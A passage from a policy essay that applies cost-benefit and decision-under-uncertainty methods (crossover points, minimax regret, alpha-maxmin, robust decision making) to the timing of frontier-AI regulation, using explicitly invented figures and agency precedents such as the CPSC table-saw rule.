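### Changing the assumptions

The crossover points depend most on the size of the catastrophe and the share of catastrophes that the rule prevents. If the loss were $10 trillion, both points would fall to a tenth, about 0.08 and 0.33 percent. If the rule prevented 10 percent of catastrophes instead of 25 percent, they would rise to about 2.1 and 8.1 percent.

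The crossover points also depend on the probability that the risk is high. If the incidents of 2026 raised that probability from 40 to 57 percent, as in the earlier calculation, the crossover points would fall to about 0.6 and 1.4 percent. An official who thought q was 2 percent would then prefer the reviewed rule to the trigger.

The trigger rule is sensitive to false alarms. Each ten-percentage-point increase in the chance that it fires when the risk is low adds $0.36 billion in costs (0.1 × 0.6 × $6 billion). With a 10 percent false alarm rate, the trigger is best only when q is between about 1.4 and 2.35 percent. With a false alarm rate above 16 percent, it is never best. It also stops being the best option if keeping it ready costs more than about $1.1 billion, or if it starts so late that it averts less than 28 percent of the preventable harm.

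A trigger that fails to fire when the risk is high is worse than one that fires when the risk is low. If the agency never issues another rule after such a failure, each ten-percentage-point increase in the chance of failure costs $0.56 billion, plus the harm that the trigger would have averted. An agency could limit this loss by setting a date on which it would issue the rule even if the trigger had not fired, provided other evidence showed high risk.

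The chance of wrongful expiry also affects the upper crossover point. If that chance is 10 percent, the reviewed rule is worth $3.1 billion, and the trigger is worth more than it until q reaches about 5 percent. If the chance is above 26 percent, the permanent rule is worth more than the reviewed rule. The trigger is then the best option up to a q of 7.75 percent, and the permanent rule is best above that.

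So far, the analysis has assumed that the agency learns for certain whether the risk is high or low from the trigger, the review or the two-year wait. The next table assumes that all three rely on a signal with the same limited accuracy, whether the risk is high or low. With the review and the wait, the agency ignores the signal when following it would do more harm than good, but it can't override an automatic trigger.

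| Accuracy of the signal | Waiting is best | Trigger rule is best | Best at higher q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Below 0.83% | 0.83% to 3.25% | Reviewed rule |
| 90% | Below 0.93% | 0.93% to 2.70% | Reviewed rule |
| 80% | Below 1.04% | 1.04% to 2.27% | Reviewed rule |
| 70% | Below 0.84% | Never | Permanent rule |
| 60% | Never | Never | Permanent rule |

In the last two rows, the agency would renew the rule whatever the review found, so the reviewed rule is worth the same as the permanent one. In this example, poor evidence therefore favors the option that would be best if the agency expected to learn nothing, which isn't waiting.

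Discounting moderately favors later action. Suppose a rule issued now costs companies $3 billion today and $3 billion in two years, the cost of keeping the trigger ready is paid today, and all other costs and benefits come in two years. At OMB's 3 percent discount rate, the crossover points rise from 0.83 and 3.25 percent to about 0.9 and 3.6 percent. At 7 percent, they are about 1.0 and 4.2 percent. Most of the increase comes from the reviewed rule, which requires companies to spend $3 billion before anyone knows whether the risk is high.

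The table also leaves out the chance to strengthen a rule. If the review led to changes that added $2 billion to the rule's benefits in the high-risk case, the reviewed rule would gain $0.8 billion. An agency that waited could presumably include some of the same improvements in its first version, so the advantage over waiting would be smaller than $0.8 billion.

### When no value of q is defensible

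An agency may be unable to defend any value of q. *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis* (Farber, 2022) surveys methods it could use in that case. Farber, a law professor, criticises Circular A-4 for recommending scenarios without explaining how to build them or what to do with the results. He mainly asks agencies to say which method they used and why, and doesn't claim that any one method is right.

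Farber also drafted replacement wording for the guidance on Legal Planet. An agency that can't quantify the likelihood of an outcome with reasonable confidence would say so, explain why the outcome matters to the rule, summarise the credible evidence, and evaluate the effects using generally accepted methods. It would have to cover low-probability catastrophes, but not pure conjecture. Farber adapted this from the federal rules on environmental impact statements because agencies and courts knew them well. The Council on Environmental Quality rescinded those rules in 2025, so that advantage is fading.

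On the invented figures, the agency's statement might read:

The alternative with the highest net benefits depends on the chance of a catastrophe in the next two years, which the agency cannot quantify with reasonable confidence. If the risk from frontier models is high, waiting is best when the chance is below about 1 percent, a trigger rule is best between about 1 and 3 percent, and a rule with a two-year review is best above that. The available evidence, which consists of contained incidents, developers' tests and expert judgment, is consistent with all three ranges.

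The agency could also report the crossover points as amounts of preventable harm, about $0.8 billion and $3.25 billion over the two years. An official who can't separately estimate the chance of a catastrophe, its size, and the rule's effectiveness would then need to judge only one quantity.

The agency needs a disciplined way to choose scenarios, or it will pick the ones that suit it. Farber lists good practices, including collecting experts' judgments independently before combining them, extrapolating trends, and examining the same data under different assumptions. He also suggests that agencies share standard scenarios, as climate researchers do, so that readers can compare rules. For frontier AI, a standard set might include slow growth in capabilities, continued doubling every four months, and a sudden jump in what models can do without supervision.

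Averaging q across the scenarios in the main table gives 2.5 percent, which favors the trigger, but a simple average assigns each scenario a probability of one third, and nobody can defend that figure either. In a well-known experiment, people prefer to bet on an urn they know is half red and half blue over one with an unknown mixture, whichever color they have to bet on. Standard decision theory treats this preference as a mistake. Farber thinks such caution is often reasonable outside the laboratory, because complete disagreement between two models suggests that nobody understands the situation, and the truth may lie outside both.

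Minimax regret is a way to compare options without averaging their values across scenarios. An option's regret in a scenario is how far its value falls short of the best option's value in that scenario. The agency finds each option's largest regret and picks the option for which it is smallest.

| Option | Regret at q = 0.5% | Regret at q = 2% | Regret at q = 5% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
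| Permanent rule | $3.1bn | $2.3bn | $1.8bn | $3.1bn |
| Wait two years | $0 | $0.7bn | $3.2bn | $3.2bn |
| Rule with a two-year review | $1.3bn | $0.5bn | $0 | $1.3bn |
| Trigger rule | $0.2bn | $0 | $0.7bn | $0.7bn |

The trigger rule ranks first, but this result depends on the range of scenarios. If the agency's highest value of q were above 6.5 percent, the reviewed rule would rank first instead. Choosing the range therefore requires some of the judgment the method was supposed to avoid.

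The regret table also relies on the 0.4 probability of high risk, which is no easier to defend than q. The agency can drop that probability by treating low risk as a separate scenario. If the risk is low, the regret is $6 billion for the permanent rule, $3 billion for the reviewed rule, $0.5 billion for the trigger and zero for waiting. If the risk is high and q is 5 percent, the regret is $12.5 billion for waiting, $5.5 billion for the trigger and zero for the permanent and reviewed rules. The reviewed rule then has the smallest maximum regret, at $3 billion. The trigger has a smaller maximum regret only if the agency is confident that q is below 2.5 percent.

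Farber considers α-maxmin the most promising method. It takes a weighted average of an option's worst and best plausible results, and the weight on the worst result, α, reflects the decision-maker's pessimism. With the 0.4 probability restored and q between 0.5 and 5 percent, the agency should wait only if α is below about 7 percent. The trigger is best if α is between about 7 and 61 percent, and the reviewed rule is best if α is higher. The method appeals to Farber largely because an official could explain such a choice to Congress without technical language. But it leaves out every result between the two extremes, and the official can't determine α from the evidence.

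In an earlier article, *Uncertainty*, Farber (2012) turned this method into what he called the α-precautionary principle. He concluded that it called for more precaution about climate change than about nanotechnology, because a technology with very large possible benefits also has a best case worth protecting. Frontier AI has both a catastrophic worst case and a very good best case. The invented example counts savings in compliance costs as the only benefit of waiting, so if the rule would also delay valuable uses of AI, α-maxmin would favor waiting or the trigger more often than these figures suggest.

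Robust decision making, which RAND researchers developed, tests each policy in hundreds or thousands of possible futures. Analysts look for policies that do reasonably well in most of them, identify the conditions in which those policies fail, redesign them, and test again. A useful small version combines three values of q (0.5, 2 and 5 percent) with three levels of signal accuracy (100, 80 and 60 percent) to make nine futures. The reviewed rule comes within $1.3 billion of the best option in all nine, while the trigger and the permanent rule each do so in six and waiting does so in five.

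The trigger fails when the signal is poor and the danger is high. An analyst might therefore redesign it so that the obligation takes effect after a year unless the agency has found the risk low. A real analysis would also vary the size of the loss, the rule's effectiveness, and how fast the danger grows.

Another approach is to reject any option that leaves the chance of catastrophe above a fixed limit. If q is 5 percent, the overall chance of a catastrophe during the two years is 2 percent if the agency waits, 1.7 percent with the trigger, and 1.5 percent with either rule issued now. A limit of 1 percent would exclude all four options. The agency would then have to look for a stronger rule, a need it would miss if it compared only timing. But someone must choose the limit, and Farber notes that economists dispute whether such standards are valid.

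Gibson and Tang (2025), in *Challenges in assessing the impacts of regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, agree with Farber that standard cost-benefit analysis suits these problems poorly. They suggest borrowing from environmental regulation to develop a standard measure of regulatory risk, along with more rigorous qualitative reasoning. A common measure would help an agency compare the options on something other than dollars, but the agency would still have to decide how much risk justifies acting before the evidence is available.

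### Whether the table gives invented numbers false authority

A sceptic could object that this arithmetic makes guesses look like knowledge. One of the tables above gives crossover points to two decimal places, though nobody could reliably distinguish a q of 1 percent from one of 5 percent. A reader who sees $4.3 billion beside $3.8 billion may conclude that the trigger rule is better and forget that both figures rest on guesses. Officials who have already decided can pick the value of q that supports their decision.

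Some commentators have blamed heavy reliance on option-pricing formulas in finance for adding to the risk of a financial crisis. Livermore replies that ignoring option value would not solve the problem, because the complaint is that the models understated risk. This is a fair reason not to abandon the concept, but it doesn't address the worry that officials will trust a particular number.

Farber rejects letting officials weigh unquantifiable catastrophes by intuition, partly because catastrophes lie so far outside most officials' experience that their intuitions are likely to be poor. He also objects on tactical grounds, because OIRA's reviewers think like economists and may give little weight to a danger that an agency describes only in words.

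A table can also show which assumption affects the decision most. In the example, changing the discount rate from 3 to 7 percent moves the upper crossover point from 3.6 to 4.2 percent. Changing the share of catastrophes that the rule prevents from 25 to 10 percent moves it from 3.25 to 8.1 percent. People who disagree about the rule should therefore spend more time on whether it would work than on the discount rate. An official who refuses to use numbers still makes the choice. If she accepts the other figures and waits, she is acting as if q were below 0.8 percent, and others can ask her to justify that estimate.

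Masinter (2020), in *The National Environmental Policy Act*, makes a similar argument about how much information an agency should gather for an environmental review. Masinter says that comparing the expected benefits and costs of more information doesn't produce easy answers, but gives agencies and courts a basis for reasoning about when to stop gathering it.

A dispute over vehicle regulation partly supports both sides. When the Environmental Protection Agency rescinded a major rule, it presented four scenarios with the same components but different assumptions about future fuel prices and how many years of fuel savings to count. Niskanen Center's *EPA's deregulatory claim doesn't survive its own cost-benefit analysis* used those scenarios to challenge the agency's claimed savings. If the critics are right, the agency still produced a misleading headline, but outsiders could use its numbers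 to find the assumption behind it.

Quantifying only the costs or only the benefits of a rule can mislead readers more than quantifying both. Frontier Economics' *Evidence to Support the Analysis of Impacts for AI Governance*, a report for the British government, estimates regulatory and compliance costs but discusses consumer harms and benefits qualitatively, which is often all the evidence allows. A hurried reader may still remember the cost and forget the harm. Including a break-even value for the harm would give readers a figure to compare with the cost.

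I think the reply succeeds if the agency publishes the whole grid and leads with the crossover points, rounded to one digit, but fails if the agency's press release gives a single net benefit. No table can reveal an option or a kind of harm that the agency left out.

### How agencies have analysed delay

Agencies have seldom published a comparison of this kind, as the Center for Growth and Opportunity complained. The offshore leasing analyses that Livermore criticised later came before the federal appeals court in Washington. In 2015 the court upheld a leasing programme for which the Department of the Interior had considered option value only qualitatively, because methods for quantifying it were not yet well established.

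The Department of Labor came closer in 2017, with an 18-month delay to parts of its fiduciary rule, which covered conflicts of interest in retirement advice. It considered a delay that would end after a stated event, such as the completion of its own review, but preferred a fixed date because companies could plan around it. It expected investors to lose relatively little in the meantime, since basic conduct duties already applied. But the department was delaying compliance with a finished rule, so its choice was narrower than whether to regulate at all. A court struck down the rule in 2018, before the delay ended.

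A rule on table saws shows what can happen when an agency does more research before deciding. In 2017, the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) proposed requiring new saws to detect a finger and stop or retract the blade before it cut deeper than 3.5 millimetres. The CPSC estimated net benefits of $625 million to $2.3 billion a year. Its staff didn't know how injuries were split among the three main types of saw, so they used break-even analysis to check that the rule would probably be worthwhile for each.

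CPSC then studied injuries from 2017 in more detail. The results suggested that saws with older blade guards were about seven times as dangerous as saws with the modular guards that a voluntary industry standard already required. According to Product Safety Letter, if that was correct, the standard was already preventing many injuries, and the rule's net benefits could be much smaller. Circular A-4 recommends more research when uncertainty like this could change the decision.

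Modular guards seemed less effective in the injury statistics than in the 2017 study. New saws had needed them since 2010 to meet the standard, but CPSC's *Safety Standard Addressing Blade-Contact Injuries on Table Saws* (2023) found no fall in injuries through 2021. It proposed largely the same rule again, with estimated net benefits of $1.28 billion to $2.32 billion a year. Its conclusion held under different assumptions about saw sales, injury rates and the cost of injuries. The main exception was the assumption about how well guards worked. If they worked as well as the 2017 study suggested, the net benefits might be positive or slightly negative.

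Six and a half years passed between the two proposals. By CPSC's 2017 figures, a delay that long would forgo roughly $4 billion to $15 billion in net benefits, before discounting. CPSC learned a good deal about injuries and new products, but the research did not change its preferred rule. The research may still have been worthwhile, because a different result might have saved buyers hundreds of dollars a saw.

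In CPSC's *Historic Table Saw Rule Could Provide Greatest Net Benefits of Any Rule*, one commissioner objected to waiting a further three years for the rule to take effect, estimating that the delay would mean 150,000 more severe injuries. The figure is probably too high for those three years, because the rule would have covered only new saws and people keep a bench saw for about ten years. It also leaves out what manufacturers would save by having time to redesign their products.

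CPSC withdrew the proposed rule in September 2025, 22 years after the inventors of a safer saw first petitioned for a standard, and said any future action would need a new proposal (CPSC 2025). The four-option table, however, assumes an agency that waits will act if the risk proves high. If there is more than about a 9 percent chance that it won't, the trigger rule is better than waiting at every value of q, even if no harm occurs during the wait.
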